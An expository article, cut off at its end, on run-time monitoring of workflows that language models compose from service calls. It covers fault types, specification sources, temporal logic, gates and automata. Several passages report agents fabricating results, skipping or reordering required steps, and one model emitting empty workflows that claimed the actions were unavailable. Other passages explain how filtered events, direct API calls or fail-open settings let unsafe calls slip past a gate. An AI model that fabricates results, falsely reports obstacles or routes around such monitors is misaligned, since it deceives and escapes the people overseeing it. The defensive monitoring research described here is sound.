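# Run-time monitoring of workflows composed by language models, including workflows that call faulty or Byzantine services

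## What a composed workflow is and how it can go wrong after deployment

Run-time monitoring checks a running program against a statement of what it should do. In a composed workflow, that program is one that a language model, called the composer, has produced from a plain-language request. The program, or plan, calls several services in some order, and an organisation may run it thousands of times after deploying it. A service is any component that the workflow calls but does not control, such as a web API (an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another), a tool, or a second model. Because other people operate the services, a workflow that used to work can fail even though nobody has changed it. A service may also return arbitrary or dishonest answers, which computer scientists call Byzantine behaviour.

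A workflow might arrange a business trip on a budget of 1,500 EUR by getting approval, booking a flight for 900 EUR and a hotel for 700 EUR, and sending a confirmation. Each booking fits the budget on its own, but together they cost 1,600 EUR. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) gives the budget and the two bookings as an example. The approval and confirmation are added here so that the workflow has one step before the spending and one after it.

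### Service composition before language models

The idea of building programs out of other people's services is about twenty-five years old. At the start of the century, companies were putting their information systems behind web servers, and a family of standards grew up around XML, a text format for structured data. SOAP governed the messages between programs, WSDL described what a service accepted and returned, and UDDI defined a registry of services. Aiello and Georgievski (2023), in *Service Composition in the ChatGPT Era*, call the pattern behind these standards publish-find-bind: a provider publishes a description of a service, and a client finds the description and then calls the service. Engineers wrote the order of the calls by hand in purpose-built languages such as BPEL (Business Process Execution Language).

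In automated composition, a program would do that work. *Initial Steps in Integrating Large Reasoning and Action Models for Service Composition* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2025) divides the process into six phases: specifying the request, discovering services, composing them, executing the composition, monitoring it, and adapting it when a service fails or circumstances change. Researchers worked on several of these phases early on. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes eFlow, a system that allowed changes to a composition while it ran, and work by McIlraith and Son that applied AI planning to the choice of services.

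The field then stalled because service interfaces gave the number and type of inputs and outputs but not their meaning. In Aiello and Georgievski's example, a composition program could read that a weather service takes two decimal numbers and a piece of text and returns a whole number, but not that it returns the temperature at a given place and time. Matching types therefore guaranteed nothing about what the finished composition would do. The alternative was for every provider to attach a contract, a machine-readable statement of what must hold before a call and what will hold after it. Researchers pursued this for years, but providers never widely adopted it. On Georgievski and Aiello's scale of automation, which runs from 0 (entirely manual) to 5 (fully automatic), the established techniques reach about level 2.

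### The 2023 trial and the question it left

Language models offered a way to compose services despite the missing contracts, because they had been trained on a great deal of informal text about what services do. On 10 May 2023 Aiello and Georgievski asked GPT-3.5 for a Python program that would take the name of a country, find the weather in its capital through the Open-Meteo service, find the local currency's exchange rate against the euro, and show the result on Google Maps. They estimated that a developer would need between a few hours and a day to write it, and the model took less than a minute. It picked a currency service that the request had not named, put the calls in a sensible order, and wrote the code to pass data between them.

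The program looked ready to run but was not. It attached an access key to the Open-Meteo address, though that service required none. It sent a city name where the service required latitude and longitude. It called a nonexistent Open-Meteo address to find the capital, then tried to read fields that the replies did not contain. Several rounds of conversation fixed some of these errors, and the model eventually added OpenStreetMap, a fourth service, to convert city names into coordinates.

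One request to one model is weak evidence, and GPT-3.5 is long obsolete. Later composers also work from better material. For instance, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Service Discovery* (2025) describes a system that searches API documentation and gives the composer only the relevant parts, because the full documentation is often too long for a model's input. A composer given the relevant documentation should be much less likely to invent an address.

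The editorial's closing question has held up better. Aiello and Georgievski asked how anyone can tell whether a composition in operation is performing as intended, and how it can cope with "run-time contingencies and non-deterministic and Byzantine service behaviors". They noted that the problem was old, and that the new question was whether a language model could help with it. Two years later, Georgievski and Aiello reviewed nine studies of composition with language models, including their own trial, and found that only one monitored execution. Beheshti and colleagues still list run-time monitoring among the things that agent systems typically lack, but their paper is a manifesto by services researchers for their own field's methods and reports no measurements.

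Publishing and finding services has become routine. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, a client connects to a server, agrees on a protocol version, requests a list of the server's tools and calls the ones it needs, as Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) explain in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*. The declarations supplied with these tools still contain little information. In July 2026 Trofimov and Novikov collected the declarations of 98,291 tools from the 4,838 remote servers in the official registry that returned any. The protocol provides four optional yes-or-no hints: whether a tool only reads, whether it destroys anything, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. About 26% of the tools had no hints. A single publisher accounted for 45% of the tools and filled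 in every field; without that publisher, the share with no hints rises to 47%. Even a complete set of hints would not tell a caller how to check whether a payment went through or how to reverse it. A tool's prose description may include these instructions, and a language model can read them, but they differ from tool to tool, so the composer must learn them separately for each one.

### Fixed code, or a model in the loop

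A deployed workflow can be fixed code, which is written once by the composer and then runs without the composer, or a loop in which a model reads the latest reply and picks the next call. *Adopting Large Language Models to Automated System Integration* (Pesl, 2025) distinguishes composition, which produces an executable artefact that people can reuse, from an agent, which calls tools while producing an answer.

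*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the fixed kind. An engineer writes a structured specification, and the composer fills in short functions of 20 to 50 lines inside templates that people have already tested. The result must pass a security scan, a check of syntax and types, a trial run in isolation, and a comparison of its outputs with known correct answers. If it fails, the composer receives the error and tries again. On 400 tasks that required choosing a function and extracting its arguments from a sentence, 384 workflows (96%) passed. The other 16 had valid code that ran without error but produced wrong values. Only the comparison with correct answers caught them, so an organisation without those answers would have deployed all 16.

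The workflows that passed always gave the same output for the same input, whereas a model called afresh for each run at its least random setting did so 95% of the time. Trooskens and colleagues report that the workflows also ran with complete reliability, but this result covers only the code, since the tasks did not involve live services that might go down or change.

Many real workflows fall between the two forms. Trooskens and colleagues also tested fixed code that calls a model for one narrow job, with the prompt, the answer format and the timing of the call all set in advance. On 5,680 scanned invoices, code with no model recovered 20.3% of the key fields, while code with these bounded calls recovered 80.0%, as many as a model working alone. A format check on such a call will catch a missing field but not a wrong figure of the right type. In their example of an insurer's drug approvals,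 a model reads the patient's body mass index from the medical notes, and a fixed rule approves a patient without diabetes if the index is at least 30 and earlier treatment has failed. The specification accepts any index between 10 and 100. Suppose the model reads 29 as 31. The value passes the check, and the code applies the rule correctly but approves a claim that the insurer should refuse.

Fixed code leaves less to monitor. The program shows every possible order of its steps, so a call out of order is a sign of trouble, and monitoring can focus on the replies and on whether the program's assumptions still hold. The trip workflow in this form cannot skip the approval unless somebody wrote it that way. If a model is in the loop, any run could skip the approval, so the order of the steps must be monitored too. The abstract of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) lists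 what goes wrong in such runs: agents repeat themselves, let one tool error cause others, drift from the goal, fabricate results, or take in corrupted content without any outward sign. The advantage of the loop is that a model can respond to a reply that no programmer foresaw. Trooskens and colleagues would keep it for tasks in which the workflow has to be discovered along the way.

### Events, traces and monitors

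An event is one recorded call, reply or change of state in a run. A trace is the sequence of events of one run, e₁, e₂, …, eₙ. If nothing goes wrong, a run of the trip workflow leaves a trace of eight events, a call and a reply for each of the approval, the flight, the hotel and the confirmation. When a model picks the steps, the harness is the natural place to record them. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that carries out its calls and returns the replies.

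A monitor is a component that reads the trace during the run and checks whether it conforms to what people intended. After the k-th event, the monitor has read only e₁ to eₖ, so "not yet decided" is often the correct report. For example, when the flight reply arrives, nobody can know yet whether the traveller will get a confirmation.

The trace can also differ from what actually happened. Trofimov and Novikov build their model of workflows on this distinction, recording external effects separately from what the caller observed of them. A payment marked "unknown" either happened or did not, but the caller has no record of which. The trace can also show an effect that never occurred, since a reply that reads "booked" adds a booking to the trace whether or not the hotel has kept a room.

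### How a service can fail

Services are software, so they have bugs. Taraghi and colleagues went through 3,282 bug reports from projects that provide MCP servers and found 407 that concerned the protocol itself. Software engineers call the defect in the code a fault and the resulting misbehaviour a failure. A caller sees only the misbehaviour, so here "service fault" means any departure by a service from its proper behaviour. These faults can be ordered by how much the caller can still assume about the service, from most to least.

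The most basic fault is a crash, in which the service stops and sends no more replies. The second is a lost reply, in which the service does the work but its reply never arrives. *Permission to Retry* (2026) gives the example of a refund that the service commits but whose acknowledgement is lost. The third is a late reply, which arrives after the caller has stopped waiting and perhaps sent the request again. When the caller's timer runs out, it cannot distinguish between these three faults. The outcome of the request is therefore unknown, and repeating the refund may pay it twice.

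A service can also return a wrong value. The reply comes on time and in the right format but is false, as when the hotel service confirms the wrong night. If the reply also reports success, the fault is a silent failure, which timers and error handlers will not detect. Byzantine behaviour is the most general fault because it has no restrictions at all. A Byzantine hotel service might confirm the room to the traveller and deny it to the travel agent, or behave perfectly in every test and badly afterwards. Either malice or corrupted memory can cause this. A Byzantine service may also crash or reply late, so defences against Byzantine behaviour cover the simpler faults too, but they add overhead and work only while few enough services misbehave. Defences against crashes do nothing about a wrong value.

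Nondeterminism is not one of these faults. A hotel search can correctly return different rooms an hour later, and a service that uses a language model may word the same correct answer in many ways.

### Where a departure comes from

When a workflow does not run as intended, the cause may be a defect in the composition, a fault in a service, or a change in the world since deployment, and the symptom often does not show which. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a failed tool call. The agent may have invented a wrong argument, or the request may have been valid but the service unavailable. The service may also have sent a malformed reply that the agent's side did not check, in which case both are at fault.

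Li and colleagues classify both changed interfaces and outages as failures of an external tool. Distinguishing the two is useful for monitoring because retrying later may work after an outage but will never fix a changed interface. Conditions other than interfaces can also change. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a payment that is properly approved, but whose supplier is added to a blocklist before the payment goes out. Every component works, yet the approval is no longer valid. Workflows that pause for hours or days face their own version of this problem. A checkpoint restores a workflow's place in its program but, as *BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) points out, not necessarily the surrounding resources that the remaining steps depend on. Testing before deployment can find a defect in the composition but cannot catch later changes, such as a blocklist entry added the following month.

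The best available count of failures by source is again from Li and colleagues, who extracted 1,196 separate failures from public issue reports and code changes on GitHub, most of them from before mid-2025. They attributed 51.7% to the agent's own behaviour and 47.5% to conditions outside it, with under 1% mixed. Failures of external APIs and tools were the largest single type, at 26.3%, followed by the agent's misuse of a tool, at 14.9%. A second person who coded 150 of the cases without seeing the first labels agreed reasonably well about the source (a kappa of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement). The shares describe what people reported, and Li and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployed systems. Models have improved a good deal since those reports, which has probably reduced the agents' share. The count also omits wrong answers that nobody noticed, which matter most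 for monitoring, because people file reports when something breaks visibly.

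## Stating what the workflow is meant to do

A monitor compares a run with a reference, which is a statement of what the run should do. An organisation can take the reference from the user's request, the generated workflow, the services' documentation, written policies, or records of healthy runs. With each of these sources, the monitor can detect only some of the ways a run departs from what was intended.

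### Sources of the reference

The request is the most authoritative source on intent because it comes from the person who wants the work done, but it is short. The trip request, for example, sets a budget of 1,500 EUR but leaves open whether the traveller will accept a non-refundable fare, or what should happen to the flight if no hotel has a room. A monitor that relied on the request alone could check little besides the budget.

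The generated workflow is much more detailed. It fixes every call, argument and branch, and a program can extract the permitted orders of calls from it. But it records what the composer decided to do, which may not be what the user wanted. Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues measured this gap in *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation* (2026), using an IBM product that turns plain requests into automation workflows. They gave 29 realistic requests, such as installing security patches, to six models under two generation procedures and ran each combination eight times, for 2,784 runs. A workflow was structurally valid if it followed the product's format, used only actions that exist, passed values of the right types and displayed correctly. Under the better procedure, which builds the workflow piece by piece, the share of valid workflows ranged from 74.1% to 97.8% across the models.

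A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged a sample of the valid workflows against the original requests. The best of the six models satisfied 16 of the 29 requests (55.2%). The model with the highest structural score, gpt-oss-120b, satisfied only two, because it often produced a workflow containing only a comment that the required actions were unavailable. Wrenn and colleagues had not yet compared the judge's verdicts with those of human experts, and much stronger composers now exist. Even so, the empty workflows show the weakness of this source, because every run of an empty workflow conforms to that workflow.

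Documentation describes what each service needs and produces, and it does not depend on the composer. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested how well models can turn documentation into contracts for 100 synthetic tools. Each contract lists the information that must exist before the call (the preconditions) and the information that the call produces (the effects), plus a risk label and an optional cost. The models recovered the preconditions almost perfectly but did less well on the effects (average F1 scores of 1.00 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect). For example, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events, when the next step needed the identifier of one particular event. When the contracts were used to choose the next tool, those that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation led to the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps. Contracts learned from execution traces,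 which show the state before and after each call, led to the right tool at every step.

Contracts learned from documentation and traces together exactly matched the handwritten ones for only 77% of tools, but agents using them completed 98% of tasks, compared with 99% with the handwritten contracts. Small errors did little harm when agents used the contracts to choose tools. They may do more harm in a monitor, where an unnecessary precondition raises a false alarm on every healthy run that does not meet it. The contracts are also too coarse to limit a price to 1,500 EUR, though they can require it to be known before payment. Because the traces came mostly from successful, simulated runs, they contained little evidence of what happens when a precondition does not hold.

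Written policies contain rules that users never think to repeat, such as who must approve spending. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a system for in-car assistants in which a model converts each policy sentence into a typed rule. For example, one sentence requires the car to close any window that is more than 20% open when the air conditioning goes on. The resulting rule specifies the call that triggers it, the reading to check, the threshold and the remedy. If the four windows are open by 25%, 100%, 0% and 10%, the rule produces obligations to close the first two. But policies can be mistaken or out of date. *PolicyBank* (2026) distinguishes an agent that breaks a written rule from one that follows a wrong rule exactly. A monitor that uses the policy as its reference can catch an agent breaking a rule, but it will approve one that follows a wrong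 rule.

Records of healthy runs show how the services behave, including behaviour that nobody documented, and engineers can use them to build statistical models of normal behaviour. But the records cannot show that normal behaviour is correct. If the trip workflow has overspent since its first day, a model built from its records will classify overspending as normal.

### When the reference repeats the composer's mistake

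If the composer misreads the trip budget of 1,500 EUR as a limit on each booking, the workflow will check the flight and the hotel separately against that limit. A monitor derived from this code will detect a run that skips one of the checks or pays a different price from the one it checked, but not that the traveller has spent 1,600 EUR in total, because the code permits it. The composer could instead write the monitor from the request, but that helps only if it reads the request correctly the second time.

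Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured a close analogue in software testing. They had five models write programs for standard benchmark tasks, kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, while tests written from the task description before any code existed detected 25%. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no difference. Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that were hard to trigger, so both rates are probably lower than they would be for ordinary mistakes. A test can also miss a fault because it tries the wrong inputs, so not every miss comes from a shared misreading. The difference between the two rates is therefore a better measure of the harm done by seeing the code first than either rate alone.

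The usual signs of quality do not expose a wrong expectation in a test. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that such a test passes on the faulty code, so an evaluation that counts passing tests counts it as a success.

One remedy is to write the reference from a separate source, such as the request or the policy, without showing the code to whoever writes it. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had models produce expected results from business requirements alone. The results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the software under test, as they should if they are independent of the software. This also costs little. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules for about $0.03 each, compared with roughly $11 for an engineer's time. All the rules compiled,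 but that doesn't show they are correct. A second model may also misread an ambiguous sentence the same way the composer did.

A person who knows what the traveller meant can correct that kind of misreading, and *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) concludes that writing a correct specification still needs a human. But people are not very good at reviewing model-written specifications. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, with Brun and Endres, 2026) reports a study in which 86 Python programmers reviewed short functions with model-written postconditions. They judged 74% of the correct postconditions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations gave no overall benefit, and poor explanations made people more confident. A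 session of ten postconditions took 45 to 60 minutes. At that rate, reviewing five properties takes about half an hour and 200 takes two working days, so it makes sense for people to review only the few properties that matter most. A traveller checking a rule about their own budget probably has an easier job than a programmer checking a stranger's function.

The organisation can also test the reference on cases where the right verdict is known. A monitor for the trip should reject a 900 EUR flight with a 700 EUR hotel and accept the same flight with a 600 EUR hotel. This pair exposes the misread budget without anyone reading the code. Somebody must work out the right verdicts and, for services that take payments, arrange test accounts. Such tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), test suites caught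 at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the intended behaviour.

### Contracts

A contract attaches a condition to a single call. Let f be the price of the flight and h the price of the hotel. The precondition for payment is then:

f + h ≤ 1,500

With prices of 900 and 700, the left side is 1,600, so the monitor can report a breach before any payment is made. It needs only the values at that moment, and a gate (a monitor that can hold back a call) can stop the payment.

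This works only if the workflow looks up both prices before paying for either. If it pays for the flight first, the hotel price is still unknown, and the precondition must use a running total:

s + p ≤ 1,500

Here, s is the amount already spent and p is the price of the next booking. The flight passes because 0 + 900 is within the budget. The hotel then fails because 900 + 700 exceeds it, which leaves the traveller with a flight and nowhere to stay. The contract worked correctly, but the workflow should have collected the prices before booking anything.

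The monitor checks a postcondition after the service replies. For the hotel, the postcondition might require that the dates in the reply match those in the request and that the charge equals h. This would catch a hotel service that confirms the wrong night, but not one that confirms the right night and books another, because the monitor can check only the reply.

### Temporal formulas over finite traces

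Other requirements concern the order of events. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli applied to computer programs in 1977, is a standard notation for them. LTL was originally defined for runs that never end, but workflow runs do end, so monitors can use a version for finite traces. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines such a version for agents' tool calls.

A formula is built from basic statements that are true or false of each event. In the trip example, "approved" is true of a reply that grants approval, "pay" of a call that spends money, and "booked" of a reply that reports a booking. "Confirmed" is true of an event that confirms a booking to the traveller, and "cancelled" of an event that cancels a booking. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any formulas, and the trace has n events.

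| Symbol | Read as | True at event i when |
|---|---|---|
| ¬φ | not φ | φ is false at event i |
| φ ∨ ψ | φ or ψ | at least one of them is true at event i |
| φ → ψ | if φ, then ψ | φ is false at event i, or ψ is true there |
| G φ | always φ | φ is true at every event from i to n |
| F φ | eventually φ | φ is true at some event from i to n |
| φ W ψ | φ until ψ, if ψ ever happens | φ is true at every event from i until ψ becomes true, or through to n if ψ never does |

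A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at its first event. The rule that there must be no payment without earlier approval becomes:

(¬pay) W approved

In a healthy run, the approval arrives at event 2 and the workflow pays for the flight at event 3. The monitor can report "satisfied" at event 2 because no payment came before the approval, and nothing later can change that verdict. If the run instead opens with the flight call, "pay" is true at event 1, before "approved" has been true. A later approval, say at event 5, cannot fix this. Computer scientists call such an opening a bad prefix, meaning that every continuation of it violates the formula. The monitor can therefore report the violation at once, and a gate can stop the call. Under this formula, one approval covers every later payment. A company that wants a fresh approval for each payment needs a different formula, and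 the plain sentence could mean either.

The rule that every booking is eventually confirmed or cancelled becomes:

G (booked → F (confirmed ∨ cancelled))

The formula means that whenever an event reports a booking, a confirmation or a cancellation must occur at that event or later. The flight booking at event 4 meets this requirement only at event 8, when the confirmation arrives. Suppose instead that the confirmation service crashes after the workflow calls it at event 7. The monitor cannot yet report a violation, because event 8 might still be the confirmation. It can report one only if the run ends after those seven events. The formula therefore has no bad prefix. It has no early "satisfied" verdict either, because the workflow could make another booking even after event 8. The verdict remains "not yet decided" until the run ends.

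If a run hangs, it may never end, so in practice the rule needs a deadline. Elkoussy and Perez include a rule that one call must follow another within a given number of steps, and a monitor can detect a breach as soon as those steps have passed. A time limit works the same way, but a slow and otherwise healthy confirmation will set off a false alarm.

The formula also has a gap. A message that confirms only the flight makes "confirmed" true, and this satisfies the rule for the hotel as well. To close the gap, the formula must distinguish the bookings:

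∀k: G (booked(k) → F (confirmed(k) ∨ cancelled(k)))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and k ranges over the bookings in the trace. The monitor substitutes each booking for k and checks the resulting formulas one by one.

### Correct answers from the wrong procedure

A correct result does not guarantee a correct procedure, so the order of steps needs checking too. Elkoussy and Perez describe two runs in which an agent answers the same question about a body of code. In one run the agent searches the files and reads the relevant one. In the other it gives the same answer from memory, and that answer will become wrong without any warning once the code changes. They tested three models on 160 questions about public Python projects, with a rule that every name and file path in the answer must appear in some tool's output. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B gave correct answers in 49.7% of runs,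 and all of those answers broke the rule. The rule is crude, since an agent that refuses to answer satisfies it automatically.

In a second experiment, seven models followed written procedures using simple arithmetic tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B scored 0.874 out of 1 on compliance, a weighted share of the rules it satisfied, but reached the right answer in only 43.3% of runs. Some ordering violations apparently occurred because models sent calls together that the procedure listed one after another. This may be harmless with arithmetic tools. In the trip workflow, approval must come before payment, but it probably doesn't matter whether the flight or the hotel comes first, and a reference that fixes their order anyway will produce false alarms.

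Elkoussy and Perez also enforced the rules during the runs, leaving "eventually" rules until the end. One version blocked a call that broke a rule and gave a warning, but let the call through if the model immediately repeated it unchanged. This raised average compliance for five of the seven models and lowered it slightly for the other two. A stricter version, which ended the run after three breaches of the same rule, lowered compliance for three models because they had no chance to recover.

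### Translating plain language into formulas

Few people who request workflows can write temporal logic. A language model can translate their sentences into it, but not always correctly. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and checked the 450 formulas by hand. First-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2.

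Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, built a harder test of 1,475 formulas from randomly generated ones, with four English wordings of each. With a few examples in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 translated 67%. Opus 4.7's accuracy fell to 48% on instructions for a robot, where it also had to match the wording to particular places and actions. Accuracy dropped as the formulas became more complex, while sentence length mattered much less. The trip formulas are far simpler than most of these, so a current model should score above these averages on them.

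Simple sentences can still go wrong if they grant or withhold permission. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and the models translated it correctly in only 17% of attempts. They tended to write that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. When one of the conditions does hold, the "if" part is false, so the whole formula is true even if somebody uses the override. The same slip could turn "pay only if approved" into:

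G (approved → F pay)

The formula requires every approval to lead eventually to a payment. If a payment is made in a run without any approval, "approved" is never true, so the formula holds and the monitor reports "satisfied" when it should flag the run.

A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. The system in *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) produced well-formed formulas 93.7% of the time, but only 27.8% had the intended meaning. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic statements in 112 aerospace requirements but combined them correctly in only 49 of the requirements. In one example, it misread "unless" as a plain negation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe, because checking a run against a wrong formula gives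 false assurance. The lowest figure in the review, 24.8% correct for GPT-4o on descriptions of planning problems, comes from an old model. Newer results are much better but still include many wrong formulas.

One safeguard is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues do this with fixed grammatical rules, so that the sentence follows the formula exactly, and then ask the user to confirm it. The faulty approval rule would become something like "always, if approved holds, then eventually pay holds". In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), the back-translator is given the rule but not the original requirement, so it cannot repeat the requirement's wording. The system then compares the translation with the requirement, and separately checks for requirements that have no rule.

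Bayat and colleagues did not measure how often users notice a wrong back-translation, and Kaufman and Murali's results suggest that many would miss the error. It may be safer to show the user a short example run in which the workflow pays without approval and ask whether the monitor should accept it. The user can answer without reading any logic, and if they say no but the formula accepts the run, the formula is wrong.

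## Observing the run and checking the order of its steps

A monitor can be an observer or a gate. An observer receives a copy of each event and reports on it while the run continues. A gate holds a call until it reaches a verdict, then releases or blocks the call. Both can check the same rule against the same events, but if the trip workflow tries to pay without approval, a gate can prevent the payment, while an observer can only raise an alarm as it goes through.

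### Attempts and effects

A monitor cannot always hold back the events it observes. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that connects monitors to workflows built with the LangGraph framework, to MCP tools, and to remote agents reached through A2A, a protocol for delegating tasks. In LangGraph, AgenticRV can hold a call to a tool that the developer has wrapped, but it can only observe the workflow taking a branch or saving a checkpoint. It can hold an outgoing request to a remote agent, but after that it receives only the status updates that the agent sends back. Even when an event is marked "before the call", the monitor may be unable to hold the call. If an engineer has set the connection to observation only, the call goes ahead whatever the monitor reports.

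When a gate can block calls, the monitor has to distinguish attempted calls from completed effects. Suppose the workflow has a budget of 1,500 EUR, has paid 900 EUR for the flight and tries to book a hotel for 700 EUR. The gate stops the call, and the workflow tries a hotel for 600 EUR instead. A monitor that adds up all attempts gets 2,200 EUR and blocks the second booking, while one that adds the new booking only to completed payments gets 1,500 EUR and allows it. The rejected attempt still belongs in the audit record, because somebody may want to know why the workflow tried to overspend. A cautious monitor counts a timed-out payment as spent until somebody checks whether it went through.

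### What the monitor has to see

Monitors rarely receive every event in full. Engineers remove card numbers and personal details, and they drop events that seem irrelevant. Ferrando gives an exact test of whether enough remains. Let τ and τ′ be any two histories that could occur, let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives of τ, and let b(τ) be the correct verdict on τ. The observation is sufficient if, for every such pair:

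obs(τ) = obs(τ′) ⟹ b(τ) = b(τ′)

A monitor can give the correct verdict on every history only if any two histories that produce the same observations have the same correct verdict. Otherwise, it will give both histories the same verdict and be wrong about one of them.

Ferrando tested this with an agent that could send a report on an incident only after somebody had approved that incident. The approvals happened in LangGraph and the reports went out through MCP, while a second monitor checked each report's destination and content. The test included eight attempts to send a report, six of them unsafe. When the gate received events from both sources with incident numbers attached, it stopped all six and released the other two. Without the incident numbers, it could not distinguish an approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B from an approval and a report for A, and one unsafe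 report went out. With only the MCP events, the gate received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. Ferrando built these cases to show the effect, so they don't measure how often it occurs.

Dropping events can also change what a rule means. In another of Ferrando's tests, approval had to come no more than six monitor steps before the action. Filtering out the diagnostic events in between leaves fewer steps to count, so a stale approval can pass. A limit in minutes, checked against timestamps, avoids this problem.

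Combining monitors can catch unsafe calls that each would miss alone. Ferrando ran a set of test workflows with 34 tool calls, six of them unsafe, under one monitor that tracked the order of events and another that checked the text and destination of reports. Each monitor alone missed two unsafe calls, but together they stopped all six and blocked none of the 28 safe ones.

### When a gate prevents every unsafe effect

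Ferrando also proves that a gate can prevent every unsafe effect if four assumptions hold. The proof covers rules for which an unsafe history stays unsafe whatever happens next. Let u be the sequence of effects so far and x the effect of the pending call. The gate releases the call only if u followed by x is safe. At the start u is empty, which is safe. A rejected call leaves u unchanged, and a released call extends it to another safe history, so the run never reaches an unsafe one.

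Every effect must pass through a gate. This condition fails if a function in the generated workflow calls the hotel's API directly instead of using the wrapped tool. It also fails if a dishonest hotel service charges the card twice for one booking, because the second charge never passes the gate.

The gate must check one call at a time, against the effects that have already happened. If the workflow books the flight and the hotel in parallel, and both checks run while the amount spent is still zero, the gate releases both calls and the traveller goes over budget. To prevent this, the gate must check and release each call as a single step, or set aside the 900 EUR as soon as it approves the flight.

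A gate must reject every unsafe call, and the workflow must wait for the gate's decision before making the call. This fails when the monitor observes too little to judge the call, as happened without the incident numbers. It also fails if the monitor runs in the background and reaches the right verdict after the payment has been sent.

Finally, the gate must stop a call if the monitor rejects it or breaks down. This fails if the connecting code cannot block calls, or if an engineer has configured the gate to release them whenever the monitor times out, which is called failing open. A fail-open gate keeps the workflow running while the monitor is down but gives up the guarantee. A fail-closed gate stops any call for which it has no usable verdict, so an outage of the monitor stops the work. The trip workflow could reasonably fail open for hotel searches, which cost nothing, and fail closed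 for payments.

Waiting for a monitor's verdict need not take long. In Ferrando's measurements, a guarded tool call took 0.30 milliseconds with no monitor, 0.57 with one and 1.17 with eight, all far less than a call to an airline over the internet. The test monitors returned verdicts immediately, so these times include the connecting code but not the checking.

### An automaton for the approval rule

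Many monitors are finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each kind of event. The rule that there must be no payment without earlier approval, written earlier as (¬pay) W approved, needs three states:

| Current state | After "approved" | After "pay" | After any other event | Verdict in this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Cleared | Broken | Waiting | not yet decided |
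| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | satisfied |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | violated |

The automaton starts in Waiting. In a good run, event 1 is the request for approval, which is neither an approval nor a payment, so the state does not change. Event 2 grants the approval, and the automaton moves to Cleared. The flight call at event 3 is a payment, but no event moves the automaton out of Cleared, so the verdict stays "satisfied" through event 8.

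In a bad run, the approver refuses and the workflow books the flight anyway. Event 1 is again the request. Event 2 is the refusal, so the automaton stays in Waiting. At event 3 the workflow calls the flight service, and the automaton moves to Broken. A gate would make this move before releasing the call, preventing the booking. The monitor needs to store only its current state, and the time it takes to process an event does not grow with the length of the run.

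The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run meets the rule, "violated" if none does, and "not yet decided" if some do and some do not. Some rules can never receive all three verdicts during a run. A monitor can report a violation of a 1,500 EUR spending limit at any point, but it can report the limit as satisfied only after the run ends. The rule that every booking is eventually confirmed or cancelled stays undecided as long as the run can continue.

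A monitor can still report whether such a rule would hold if the run stopped now. ContrAgent, described in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026), uses this distinction to divide the verdict "not yet decided" in two. When a session ends, it lists the duties still outstanding and prompts the agent to carry them out. If the agent does not, the verdict becomes "violated".

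The automaton can never leave the Broken state, which is right for a historical record but causes problems in a gate. Suppose the workflow tries to pay, the gate blocks it, and the workflow then gets approval and tries again. If the automaton counted the blocked attempt, it is still in Broken, and a gate that blocks on every "violated" verdict will reject the approved payment and all later ones. As Ferrando notes, these rejections are not evidence that the later calls are unsafe.

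ContrAgent avoids the problem by removing a rejected call from the trace that the monitor reads, which returns the automaton to Waiting. Ferrando's example monitor checks only whether each call is allowed given what has happened. It blocked a report containing a secret and later let a harmless one through. Resetting the whole monitor after each rejection would be a mistake, because that would also erase its record of approvals, withdrawals of approval and money already spent. An organisation that wants a permanent record of rejected attempts can run a separate observer.

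### Monitors for BPEL processes

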